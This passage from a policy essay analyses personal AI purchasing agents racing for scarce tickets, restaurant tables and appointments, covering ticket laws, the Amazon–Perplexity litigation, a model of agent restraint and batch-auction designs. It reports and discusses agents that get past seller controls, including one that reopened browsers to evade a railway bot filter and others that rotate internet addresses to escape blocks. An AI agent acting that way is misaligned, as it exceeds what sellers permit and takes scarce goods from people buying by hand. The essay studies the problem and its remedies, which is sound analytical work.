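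A telephone line limits an agent's speed without a rule. However fast the agent dials, it can't start until Strauss answers, and then it has to talk at the pace of speech while other callers wait. But the line doesn't keep agents out. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one recently rang Strauss with a realistic voice and admitted it was an AI when he asked. He told it never to call again.

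If sellers set the rules, Strauss's instruction should have applied to every agent, but it reached only one bot on one call. Unless the company behind that bot recorded the instruction and applied it to its other users, the next diner's agent would call the next morning in good faith. To bind all buyers at once, a seller needs a place to post rules where all their agents will read them.

Booking by phone also favours some people over others. A nurse working on a ward can't phone at 11 or reload a booking page at noon. Infostart also quotes Kimberley Coke, who relies on personal contacts at restaurants to get good tables for paying celebrities. A restaurant that chooses its diners by phone may prefer people it knows. The ownership argument allows this, but strangers may have had a fairer chance on the booking page.

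### The BOTS Act, element by element

American law gives some sellers' rules more force than a company's terms of service can. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, which Congress passed in 2016, makes it illegal to get around certain controls on ticket websites. Its main prohibition has four elements:

1. The tickets are for an event open to the public, such as a concert, play or match, at a venue that holds more than 200 people, and the organisers promote it or sell tickets across state lines.
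2. The ticket seller's website has a security measure, an access control or some other technological control.
3. The seller uses that control to enforce a posted limit on how many tickets a person may buy, or to protect posted rules about the order in which people buy.
4. Somebody circumvents the control.

A second prohibition covers selling tickets obtained this way. It applies to sellers who took part in the circumvention, could control it, or knew or should have known about it.

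Suppose a fan asks an agent for two tickets to an arena concert with a posted limit of four. The agent enters the virtual waiting room once, like any other visitor. When the site admits it, it picks two seats and pays within a second. The Act covers the event and the site's controls, but the agent has not broken the Act because it has circumvented none of those controls. Being a hundred times faster would not have changed this, since neither prohibition refers to speed or, despite the Act's name, to bots.

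Small changes to the story make the answer less certain. Many sites ask visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. If the fan solves it and the agent does the rest, the legal position is much the same. If the agent solves it, and the seller uses the puzzle to protect its purchase limit or buying order, a prosecutor could argue that the agent has circumvented a control. The legal risk would be greater if the agent entered the waiting room through ten browsers under different names to improve its chance of an early place, or if it behaved as Instinct did on the Indian railway's site, where it opened a fresh browser each time the bot filter rejected it.

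If the concert's seller bans bots only in its terms and has no technology to enforce the ban, an agent that ignores it breaches a contract but doesn't violate the Act. The seller may still cancel the tickets.

A speed limit could gain legal force in the same indirect way. Ticketmaster might use software to block anyone who refreshes more than once in three seconds, and an agent might keep changing its internet address to escape the block. This would violate the Act if the three-second rule protects the posted buying order, which lawyers could dispute. The Act would apply only because the seller had posted a rule and built a control to enforce it, so a fan who lost out to the agent would have no complaint about its speed alone.

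The BOTS Act does not cover restaurant reservations, because they are not tickets to an event. It therefore does not support Resy's ban on outside bots, even if an agent gets around the site's controls.

### Enforcement against ticket brokers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the Act, and state attorneys general can also sue. The FTC brought its first cases only in January 2021, against three ticket brokers in New York. It accused them of using automated software, disguised internet addresses and hundreds of accounts in false names to buy tickets for resale. The brokers agreed to judgments of about $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

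In March 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to enforce the BOTS Act rigorously, and that August it sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker. The FTC says the company bought 379,776 tickets in about 14 months for nearly $57 million, including 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which it bought through 49 accounts despite a limit of six. That averages fewer than six per account, so each purchase could have looked legitimate by itself. The FTC alleges that the company broke the law by using many accounts as if they belonged to different people. Key Investment Group has denied using bots, but the FTC doesn't need to prove that it did.

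All four brokers bought in bulk for resale, and the FTC would gain little by pursuing a fan whose agent buys two seats. It could have more reason to pursue the maker of a popular agent. If a company designed its software to bypass waiting rooms for a million users who each bought two tickets, it would have helped to circumvent controls on a scale no broker has reached.

### Ticket and reservation laws elsewhere

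Since May 2022, European Union countries have had to ban traders from reselling event tickets to consumers if the traders used automated means to get around a limit on how many tickets a person can buy or any other rule of the sale. The ban doesn't apply to a fan who uses an agent to buy two seats for personal use, even if the agent breaks the box office's rules, because the fan is neither a trader nor a reseller.

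Britain's Breaching of Limits on Ticket Sales Regulations, in force since July 2018, make it a crime to use software to buy tickets online with intent to get more than the seller's limit allows and with a view to financial gain for oneself or someone else. In England and Wales, the fine is potentially unlimited. A parent whose agent buys six tickets for the family when the limit is four breaks the seller's rule but does not commit this offence, because no one is seeking a profit.

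New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, stops websites and apps from listing or selling a restaurant's reservations without the restaurant's written agreement. Restaurants and their authorised booking sites can still charge what they like. Holland & Knight (2025) point out that the law does not prohibit resale as such, though press reports often describe it as a ban on resale. Resy supported the law and in 2025 wrote to legislators in California, Florida and Illinois to back similar measures.

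An agent that books a table for its user doesn't list or sell a reservation in the ordinary sense. A company that advertised tables at particular restaurants and charged for each successful booking would come closer to the conduct the law targets. Charging a monthly fee for an assistant that also reads email and books flights seems legally safer, though much depends on how a court interprets "selling".

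| Law | Speed | Circumvention | Quantity | Resale | Fan's agent quickly buys two tickets or books one table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US BOTS Act | Not an element | Required for the main prohibition | Relevant if a control enforces a purchase limit | Covered by a separate prohibition | Lawful if it circumvents no control; restaurant tables are outside the Act |
| EU ticket ban | Not an element | Required, by automated means | One of the rules a trader might evade | Required | Outside the ban |
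| UK ticket regulations | Not an element | No separate requirement | Intent to exceed the limit required | A view to financial gain required | No offence within the limit |
| New York reservation law | Not an element | Not an element | Not an element | Listing or selling without the restaurant's agreement | Probably outside the law |

Legislators in all four places could have banned buying faster than a person can, but none did. They mostly protected the limits and permissions that sellers had set, which fits the view that the seller should decide. But their silence on speed is weak evidence that they approve of fast personal agents, because they were writing about brokers, before ordinary diners and concertgoers had such agents.

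### Amazon, Perplexity and advertising

One objection is that sellers may have selfish reasons to keep agents out. Amazon has sued Perplexity, the AI company that makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' accounts, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

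Amazon earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, up 26% from a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026). An agent that goes straight to the right product bypasses the sponsored listings around it. This gives Amazon a motive to restrict agents, but it doesn't show that the security concerns are a pretext, since software that logs into customers' accounts would also worry a retailer that carried no advertisements.

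Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a judge temporarily barred Comet's assistant from customers' accounts. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that the court decided it is the user who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the assistant shops. Comet runs on the user's own machine. It sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity and gets instructions back, but Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

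Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but in September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues, and on December 1 a federal judge in California cut back Amazon's amended complaint but let its claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

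The appeals court did not give agents a general right to shop wherever their users like. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* notes that the judges confined the ruling to the facts before them, and that sellers may still use their terms of service and technical barriers. The reasoning may also not extend to an agent like Instinct, which opens the seller's site in a browser on a cloud computer, so that a machine the user doesn't own communicates directly with the seller. And if the user is the one who accesses the site, the user is the obvious person for the seller to penalise, as Resy did when it deactivated the investor's account.

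A customer who wanted to challenge such a penalty at Amazon would probably have to do so in private, because Amazon's conditions of use have sent most customer disputes to individual arbitration since August 14. PPC Land points out that one customer's award has no effect on another's case. Courts will therefore have few chances to consider whether a rule about agents treats ordinary customers fairly.

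An agent making an ordinary purchase is arguably free to ignore a rule the seller made for selfish reasons, since a ban on agents that protects advertising may cost shoppers money by making it harder to compare prices. With scarce goods, however, a ban takes away the user's advantage over other buyers, who benefit whatever the seller's motive was. If Amazon kept agents out of a console release only to protect its advertising, people trying to buy a console by hand would still have a better chance, and the agent's user could also try to buy one that way.

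A seller's motive matters more when it makes exceptions to its rules. Stephanie Cohen of Cloudflare, a company that helps websites manage their traffic, told Digiday that brands want agents to give them the information they would have got directly from the customer. Amazon cut off Muse for breaking its conditions of use but is reportedly considering letting it back in. A seller that admits agents in return for data or new customers has no particular reason to choose those that are considerate toward people booking by hand.

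Sellers may also fail to enforce limits they have posted. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, alleging that the companies knowingly let brokers exceed ticket limits and then earned fees when the brokers resold the tickets on Ticketmaster. The complaint cites an internal review in which five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts. Live Nation disputes the allegations. If they are true, an agent that respected the posted limit would have followed a rule that Ticketmaster was not enforcing against brokers.

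Letting sellers set the rules is hardest to justify when buyers can't go elsewhere, as with driving tests. The testing authority also holds its slots for the public rather than as private property. In November 2025 the British government announced that only learners themselves would be able to book car driving tests, which would shut out the businesses that had been reselling slots. An agent should follow a rule like that, mainly because a government accountable to voters made it for the benefit of learners, and there is less reason to follow a rule that only saves the authority trouble.

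### When the seller has posted no rule

Many sellers have never mentioned purchasing agents, but they often have an older ban on robots or "automated means" that already covers agents, as eBay did before February. A restaurant with no policy of its own may also take bookings through a site that has one. The diner has then agreed to the site's terms, even though the site doesn't own the tables and the chef might not mind an agent.

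A seller's silence about speed is easier to interpret when the seller has approved an agent and given it an official connection, because the seller can then count the agent's requests and slow them down at any time. If the seller does neither, the agent's maker can reasonably assume that the seller accepts the pace, though people booking by hand may still object.

An open web page with no relevant rule is the difficult case. Suppose a potter sells 30 bowls from her own small site at noon on the first of each month, and they always sell out. She has no terms of service. Whatever she hasn't forbidden could be treated as allowed, since a sentence on the page would be enough to forbid it, but only if she knows that agents visit her site and will look for that sentence. Digiday reports that there is no industry-wide protocol and that companies don't agree on what an AI agent is. Muse was less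 than three months old at the end of November, so a small seller's silence may only mean that she hasn't heard of the problem.

The agent's maker could instead ask what the potter would probably say. Large sellers are a poor guide to her wishes because they have advertising, partnerships and millions of accounts to protect. Those that have published rules mostly refuse agents they haven't approved, which suggests caution, but her own conduct is better evidence. She could raise the price and doesn't, which suggests that she cares who gets the bowls or at least wants many people to be able to afford them. She also built the page for human visitors. By opening it to the public, she invited visits at roughly the pace people make them, and a check every 0.4 seconds is much faster than anything she is likely to have had in mind.

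When a seller of scarce goods has posted no rule, human speed is a sensible default. The limit here is meant to respect the seller, so the potter could lift it with one sentence, but the agent's user could not switch it off.

Opponents can rightly object that this brings back the guesswork that the seller's rules were supposed to replace, but buying at full speed when the seller is silent is also a guess. If an agent treats silence as permission, the bowls go to whoever has the fastest software, which the potter didn't choose either. An agent can follow the seller's rules and add none of its own only where the seller has set rules. A stronger objection is that a user whose agent holds back may lose a bowl to an agent whose maker interprets silence differently, without the restraint helping the potter or anyone else.

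Asking the seller is often best. A company with many users could send one message to a seller whose goods keep running out, then apply the answer to all its agents. It should not leave the asking to the agents. If 600 diners' agents each called Bouchon Racine to find out whether it takes calls from agents, Strauss would spend hours answering the same question.

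## Whether restraint by some agents would help human buyers

When an agent holds back from buying one of the potter's bowls, the bowl may go to a person buying by hand or to another fast agent. The fairness argument holds only if the person gets it, which depends mostly on how many other fast buyers are in the sale.

### A hundred tickets and three kinds of buyer

Suppose a theatre puts 100 tickets on sale at noon. Scalper bots want 60 of them, 50 people have each asked a personal agent to buy one, and another 1,000 people are each trying to buy one by hand. The bots are fastest, followed by the personal agents and then the people buying by hand. Each group buys all it wants before the next group gets a chance, and buyers of equal speed have equal chances.

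At full speed, the bots take 60 tickets and the agents take the other 40, so each agent's user has an 80% chance of getting a ticket and people buying by hand get none.

If all 50 agents slow down to human speed, 1,050 buyers share the 40 tickets that the bots leave, and each has a 40/1,050 chance of getting one, or about 3.8%. People buying by hand can expect to get about 38 of these tickets, and the agents' users about two.

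Suppose 50 agents, each buying one ticket, compete with human buyers for 40 tickets. If only one agent slows down, the other 49 still take every ticket, so the slow agent's user has no chance of getting one and human buyers still get nothing. Human buyers gain only if more than ten agents slow down, because otherwise at least 40 fast agents remain.

| Agents that slow down | Tickets left for slow buyers | Tickets people can expect | Chance for a slowed agent's user | Chance for a fast agent's user |
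|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 82% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 11 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 30 | 20 | 19.4 | 1.9% | 100% |
| 45 | 35 | 33.5 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 50 | 40 | 38.1 | 3.8% | – |

The first ten agents to slow down therefore help only the users of the other 40, whose chances rise from 80% to 100%. Even if all 50 slow down, the same number of people see the play, but about 38 tickets move from people who have agents to people who don't.

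### When one agent's restraint is enough

Without the scalper bots, however, the 50 agents in the same sale get a ticket each, and the 1,000 people share the other 50. If one agent slows down, the other 49 buy first and leave 51 tickets for 1,001 slower buyers. The 1,000 people can then expect to get 50.95 tickets between them, almost one more than before. The slower agent's user sees their chance of getting a ticket fall from 100% to about 5%.

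In general, let *S* be the number of tickets, *F* the number that the remaining fast buyers want, *H* the number of people buying by hand, and *k* the number of agents that have slowed down. When *F* is less than *S*,

Tickets people can expect = (*S* − *F*) × *H*/(*H* + *k*).

Restraint by some agents helps human buyers only once demand from the remaining fast buyers falls below the number of tickets. Until then, human buyers get none. With the bots, fast buyers' demand starts at 110 for 100 tickets, so the first ten agents to hold back do not help human buyers. Without the bots, it starts at 50, so each agent that holds back leaves more tickets for them.

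A simple test is whether people buying by hand already get some of the stock. If they do, the fast buyers must have bought all they wanted, so one more agent holding back will leave more for people. If eight agents each want one of the potter's 30 bowls and no other software is buying, people get 22 bowls, or nearly 23 if one agent slows down. A human-speed default would therefore help most in places that include small sellers without rules. It would help least where fast buyers already take everything, although people have most reason to complain there.

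The test applies to each kind of ticket separately, because a concert may still have upper-tier seats an hour after the front rows sold out in seconds.

### Cancelled tables

The threshold is sharp because faster groups always buy first in the example. Checking often for cancelled restaurant tables improves an agent's odds of getting one but doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose 50 people check for a cancelled table every ten minutes and two agents check every 18 seconds, all using scripts that book as soon as they see an opening. By the same reasoning as for a single agent, the agents get the table 64% of the time and the people 36%. If one agent slows to the people's pace, the people's share rises to 48%, even though the other agent does not slow down.

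The benefit of one agent's restraint shrinks quickly as the number of fast agents grows. With ten fast agents, people get the table 12% of the time, and only 13% if one of those agents limits its speed.

### How much of a sale scalper bots take

The bots' 60 tickets in the example match a figure from the early 2010s. Ticketmaster told The New York Times that bots had bought more than 60% of the most desirable tickets for some shows, according to Hits Daily Double's *Live Nation battles bots*. This is weak evidence about the average concert because it covers only the best seats at certain shows.

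*Event Ticket Sales*, a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found no comprehensive data on how common bots were. One ticket company believed bots made 21% of online inquiries for two popular shows, but an inquiry is only an attempt to use the system. Another company said it could never be certain whether a buyer had used a bot.

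Resale figures are only a rough check because they include tickets from fans who could no longer go and from brokers who had bought without bots. A study that GAO cites found that buyers resold about 5% of tickets on average at 56 popular concerts in 2004, with a range from 3% to 17%. In GAO's own sample of 22 events, between 3% and 38% of seats were up for resale.

Resellers can also take a much larger share of the public sale than of all seats. Fortune (2016) reported the New York attorney general's finding that only about 46% of tickets for top-grossing shows were reserved for the public. The rest went to presales, such as those for fan clubs, and to industry insiders. If an event put 46% of its seats on public sale and all of the 38% up for resale came from that sale, resellers would have bought 83% of the seats offered to the public. That is an extreme case, because brokers also buy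 in presales.

*Testimony of Daniel M. Wall* (Wall, 2026) gave the Senate newer figures on behalf of Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent company. On Billie Eilish's 2025 tour, buyers in three states could transfer their tickets freely, and 40% of orders there had every ticket transferred to someone else, compared with 5% in states where Eilish could limit resale to face value. Live Nation treats the transfer of every ticket in an order as a strong signal that a broker placed it.

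The gap of 35 percentage points suggests that brokers placed a large minority of orders where resale was profitable. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the three states (New York, Illinois and Colorado) may attract more brokers anyway, and Wall concedes that brokers try to hide their transfers. Live Nation also has a stake in how people see the problem. The FTC is suing it over broker purchases, and *So Casually Cruel* (2026), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how Ticketmaster profits from resale fees.

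Wall's most dramatic figure, the 566 million bots a day that Ticketmaster blocked in late 2025, is of little use here because it counts failed attempts, and one scalper can make millions of them.

The Irish Times' *One tout, 2,000 U2 tickets and a potential £1m pay-day* (November 2026) described a snapshot of StubHub just after U2's four London shows sold out. The site listed 7,819 U2 tickets, of which one seller had more than 2,000 and private sellers had only 562. The stadium holds roughly 60,000 people, so even if every listing was for London, they made up about 3% of the seats across the four shows. Other resale sites would add to that. A campaigner suspected bots or "speculative selling", in which a tout sells tickets before having them, so some of the listed tickets may not have existed.

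A single broker's purchases can also look small. According to CBS News, Key Investment Group allegedly bought 2,280 tickets across 38 Taylor Swift concerts. That is an average of 60 per stadium show.

None of these sources directly measures bots' share of a public sale, but together they suggest that people buying by hand still get many of the tickets at most large concerts. If so, one agent's restraint could free a ticket for a human buyer. The version of the example in which restraint by ten agents doesn't help human buyers is a better fit for front-row seats and very small restaurants.

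### Who takes the tickets that agents leave

The example also assumes that scalper bots want exactly 60 tickets, but a scalper wants any ticket that will resell for more than it cost. Buyers can resell deliberately underpriced tickets at a significant markup, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tickets for Live Entertainment Events* (2026). Wall puts the average resale price of a broker's concert ticket at twice face value. Because more than 1,000 people in the example want the 100 tickets, a scalper could probably resell all of them at a profit.

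The effect on people therefore depends on why the bots stop at 60 tickets. If they have only enough accounts or money for 60, they can't take the ones that agents leave. If they are still buying when tickets run out, they will take at least some of them. Suppose all 50 agents slow down and the bots take 30 of the 40 remaining tickets. Slow buyers share the last ten, and people can expect 9.5 tickets instead of 38.

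Scalpers seem ready to buy more tickets than they do now. The singer Raye said in October 2026 that scalpers had created "hundreds of thousands of fake registrations" for one show at the Royal Albert Hall, which seats about 5,000. Her team went through the list by hand to find real fans, according to LBC's *Viagogo calls for ticket market overhaul after Raye’s ‘absurd’ anti-bot measures*. Scalpers use fake registrations to improve their chances, so the number overstates how many tickets they wanted, but it suggests they would have taken more than they got.

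Most tickets that scalpers buy still reach fans, but at a higher price. The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group resold only some of its tickets for about $64 million, more than it had paid for all of them. If scalpers buy the tickets that restrained agents leave, the agents' restraint raises the price other fans pay.

### Tables that stay empty

Taking a restaurant booking from a scalper bot makes an empty table less likely, a benefit that taking it from another diner's agent lacks. Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* reports that from April to October 2024, bots and brokers failed to show up four times as often as Resy's users in general and cancelled within 24 hours of the meal twice as often. The owners of the New York restaurant Don Angie explain that a reservation nobody buys from the scalper becomes a no-show, often too late for the restaurant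 to fill the table.

Suppose that 5% of ordinary diners don't turn up and 20% of scalped bookings go unused. If scalpers booked 60 tables, 12 would stay empty. If ordinary diners booked them, three would. Stopping the scalpers would therefore fill nine more tables. Slowing down a personal agent that books for someone who intends to show up wouldn't fill any more.

Resy's comparison does not cover personal agents, and it would be wrong to apply the fourfold rate to them, because their users want the meal and have no unsold reservations. But agents make booking so easy that some users may hold tables at several restaurants and decide on the night. If that became common, agents would waste tables too. OpenTable's limit of one reservation per meal time would deal with this better than a speed limit, since a slow agent can also make spare bookings.

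### Buyers without an assistant

A recent simulation tested whether assistants harm people without one by affecting prices, rather than by winning races for scarce goods. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) built a car rental market in which language models played 200 renters and six companies that could change their prices and fees. Half the renters received an assistant that could cancel an unwanted extra charge, and a tenth never had an assistant.

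The worry was that the companies would raise daily rates to make up for the lost charges, so that renters without assistants would pay for other people's savings. A simpler model with fixed rules predicted that these renters would pay an extra $3.60 a day. Over 30 simulated markets, they paid an extra $0.40 a day, with a 95% confidence interval from a saving of $0.60 to an extra cost of $1.30. Renters with assistants saved $8.70 a day. The result depended on the sellers. In a variant with different simulated renters, those without assistants paid an extra $5.60 a day.

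Where there is enough for everyone, assistants need not leave other buyers noticeably worse off. That supports confining a human-speed limit to scarce goods, but it does not show that fast agents are harmless in a sale that sells out. Huang and Xiao describe no cap on the number of cars. About one in six days without an assistant ended with no car because the simulated renter never finished a booking, not because another buyer had taken the last one.

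With assistants, such days almost disappeared. But if cars were scarce, each extra booking an assistant completed would leave one fewer car for somebody else, even if the assistant was no faster than a person.

### A shared default among large providers

Restraint may work only if many agents take part, so the companies that run them are better placed than individual users to organise it. Suppose three companies run 30, 15 and five of the 50 agents in the ticket example. If only the largest company slows its agents, human buyers can expect 19.4 tickets. If only the smallest does so, human buyers gain nothing.

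If only the largest company slows its agents down, its users' chances of getting a ticket fall from 80% to under 2%, while its rivals' users become certain to get one. If the two largest companies slow down together, human buyers can expect 33.5 tickets in total, and the third company's five users are still certain to get one each.

A shared default of this kind would hurt the agents' users in the ticket sale, because they are much better off if everyone's agent is fast (80%) than if everyone's is slow (3.8%). The gains from slowing down go to people outside the agreement, so the companies' own customers have no reason to want it. In the usual wasteful race, such as when only agents are competing for a table, they can all slow down without changing anyone's chances, so an agreement doesn't hurt their users.

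The companies would also need a common way for their agents to recognise a scarce good and slow down when buying it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the technical standards that agents now use. One lets an agent reach a resource, another lets it pay, and a third establishes its identity and record. The paper lists the question of who gets a resource that many agents want as "Not yet answered".

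### Whether competition law would allow an agreement

Makers of agents can compete on speed, as Shinn has done with Instinct's five-second checks. A promise between rivals to stop competing on speed looks like an agreement to sell a worse product, and such agreements are generally suspect under competition law, even when their aim is good.

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the law does not let competitors justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies that agreed to slow their agents because fast ones are unfair would risk having their defence rejected for the same reason.

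European law is somewhat more flexible. It can exempt an agreement that brings wider benefits if the restriction is necessary and consumers receive a fair share of those benefits. The European Commission once let washing machine makers agree to drop their least efficient models, partly because buyers would save on electricity. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

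A human-speed agreement falls between the two European cases. It would be meant to serve the public, but the customers it disadvantaged would get little in return. Under the Commission's guidelines, benefits to a wider group count mainly when that group largely overlaps with the affected customers. Companies could argue that the groups overlap because people who use an agent for one purchase may make the next by hand. That is true of some people, but the argument would be weaker for users who send an agent every time.

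Companies can reach a similar result in safer ways. Each company can independently choose a slow default. Companies can also jointly ask legislators for a rule. They can probably agree on a common format for reading the limits sellers post, as long as each seller sets its own. An agreement on the format would leave the companies free to compete on everything the seller allows.

### Users who switch to faster agents

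Even a lawful default speed limit would help human buyers only if enough users kept to it. In the example with two slow companies and one fast one, a user of a slow agent has a 3.3% chance of getting a ticket. Switching to the fast company guarantees a ticket for the first 35 people who switch. After that, there are 40 fast agents for the 40 tickets, and people buying by hand again get none.

Users may not have to leave the slow company to use a faster agent. Someone can keep Muse for email and travel and use a specialised service, such as TableSweep, for a hard-to-get table. A company could therefore keep nearly all its users and still lose most of the purchases where its restraint would have mattered.

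Some people would keep using a speed-limited agent out of habit, especially those who seldom try to buy scarce goods and may never notice the limit. Others might stay because they approve of it. But users who keep missing out have the strongest reason to switch to a faster rival, and those users alone could book every table at a small restaurant. A shared default speed limit would probably last longest for mildly scarce goods, which a slow agent still gets often enough to keep its users content.

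### A duty that changes no outcome

Defenders of restraint can reply that an action may be wrong even if stopping it helps nobody. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and work harder. Williams objected to any moral theory that treats accepting the job as obviously right, because he thought people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. An agent's maker might likewise say that it is responsible for its own software, whatever its rivals release.

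This reply works best when the agent would be breaking a rule or deceiving the seller. A company shouldn't create false accounts just because other companies do. Each one it declines to create means one less wrong, even if a rival gets the ticket.

The argument for refusing to take part in a wrong that others will commit anyway is less persuasive when the only objection to an agent is its speed. If the reason to slow down is that people deserve a real chance to buy, slowing down doesn't serve that reason when they will still have no chance. Fair play doesn't clearly require it either, since one slow agent among 49 fast ones has no shared practice to support. In Bernard Williams's example, George gives up his own salary when he refuses a job in weapons research, whereas the maker of a slow agent gives up its user's ticket. A maker that wants to avoid taking part therefore at least needs the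 user's consent.

A more practical version of the reply is that nobody knows in advance how many other agents will hold back. In the ticket sale, an agent's restraint frees a ticket for a slower buyer only if at least ten of the other 49 agents also slow down. If each does so independently with a probability of 10%, the agent's user gives up a nearly 90% chance of a ticket for about a 2% chance of freeing one. If the probability is 50%, the agent's restraint is very likely to free a ticket.

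The duty is therefore much easier to defend once other companies have accepted it. A company could announce that its agents will slow down as soon as its main rivals' agents do, which would spare its users a pointless sacrifice. Its lawyers might object, because American regulators have treated such public offers as invitations to collude.

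## Sale designs that take away the advantage of speed

Sellers can choose a way of selling that doesn't reward speed instead of slowing fast buyers down. Economists who study market design, the choice of rules for allocating things, blame the race to buy first on the first come, first served rule rather than on the buyers, because that rule rewards even the smallest lead.

### Trading races on stock exchanges

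Economists have worked out this argument most fully for stock exchanges. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue that traders race to be fastest because exchanges handle orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a trader in New York offers to sell a fund that tracks the American stock market for $100.00, and prices in Chicago then rise so that the fund is worth $100.10. The trader hurries to cancel the offer while others hurry to accept it, and the 10 cents go to whoever's message arrives first. If everyone buys equipment twice as fast, someone's message still arrives first and the prize is still 10 cents.

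Budish and colleagues found this pattern in real prices. A typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit on each hardly changed. Meanwhile, one company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treats them as simultaneous, and then executes trades at a single price. In the example, several traders would bid for the fund within the same interval and push its price to about $100.10, so a trader would gain nothing by arriving a millionth of a second before the others.

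*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured the races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data leave out. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the exchange's computers handled the winner's message first even though a loser's had arrived slightly earlier, so the outcome of a race at these speeds is already partly random.

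The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make it 17% cheaper for investors to trade immediately.

### Differences between shares and restaurant tables

A tenth of a second is a long time for a trading computer, but a diner needs several seconds to click through a checkout. A batch for human buyers has to last at least as long as the time between their checks of the page. If a restaurant collected requests for one minute after each cancellation, a diner who checks every ten minutes would have a 10% chance of looking in time, while an agent that checks every 18 seconds would always look in time. A ten-minute window would give both a chance to submit a request.

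A batch auction also replaces competition on speed with competition on price, which sellers who deliberately keep prices low don't want. They have to draw lots instead, and they need some way to tell who is entering, because someone with ten accounts has ten times the chance of winning. Exchanges mostly avoid this problem because extra accounts don't help in an auction. Bidding $50 for a table from ten accounts is no better than bidding it from one.

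Batches suit restaurant bookings better than share trading in one respect, because share prices carry information that batches delay. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, when Taiwan's exchange switched from batches to continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, although the fastest traders took more of the gains. When a restaurant table has a fixed price, there is no price to discover, so batches only make diners wait for an answer, which matters little if dinner is three weeks away.

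### The black market in appointments

Free appointments at public offices resemble restaurant tables much more than shares do. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) studies how scalpers take these appointments and how an office could stop them. The *American Economic Review* published it in 2021.

Research by Hakimov and colleagues began with a request from the German Foreign Office, according to the American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021). After the Syrian civil war started, visa interview slots at German consulates in the Middle East disappeared almost as soon as they went online, yet many of the people who had supposedly booked them never came. Scalpers were selling the free slots for as much as $500. The researchers found similar markets for driving licence appointments in the United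 States and for hospital appointments in China, where scalpers charged up to 50 times the official price.

The consulates checked identity, but scalpers had a way around that:

1. Their software booked every slot under invented names.
2. A customer paid for a slot.
3. The scalper cancelled one of the false bookings, and the slot reappeared on the site.
4. The software immediately booked it again in the customer's real name.

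The Foreign Office tried adding slots, giving some out by email, hiring private firms and waiting before it put cancelled slots back online, but scalpers carried on. A delay doesn't hinder software that checks constantly, and Hakimov and colleagues point out that unannounced release times can even help scalpers, because hardly anyone else will be looking. A restaurant that released its tables at random times to stop purchasing agents would run into the same problem.

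Hakimov and colleagues propose a batch system. The office collects applications for a set period, such as a day, with one application allowed per identity. It then gives everyone a slot if there are enough, and otherwise draws lots. Cancelled slots go into the next batch, so a scalper can't pass a slot to a customer by cancelling it.

With *m* slots and *N* applications, where *N* is larger than *m*, each application succeeds with probability *m*/*N*. A customer who pays a scalper to apply has the same chance as one who applies for free, so customers have no reason to pay.

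The design needs both the batch and the identity check. Without the check, a scalper could enter thousands of false names, win nearly all the slots and sell them. Without the batch, a scalper could take customers' orders in advance and book in their real names before anyone else could click. A personal agent also books quickly in its user's real name, so identity checks won't stop it, but its speed gives it no advantage in a batch.

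### The laboratory experiment

Hakimov and colleagues tested the two systems on 240 people at the Technical University of Berlin. Each group of six had one scalper and five people seeking appointments, who competed for four slots in each of 40 rounds. In half the rounds all five seekers took part, so demand exceeded supply, and in the other half only three did.

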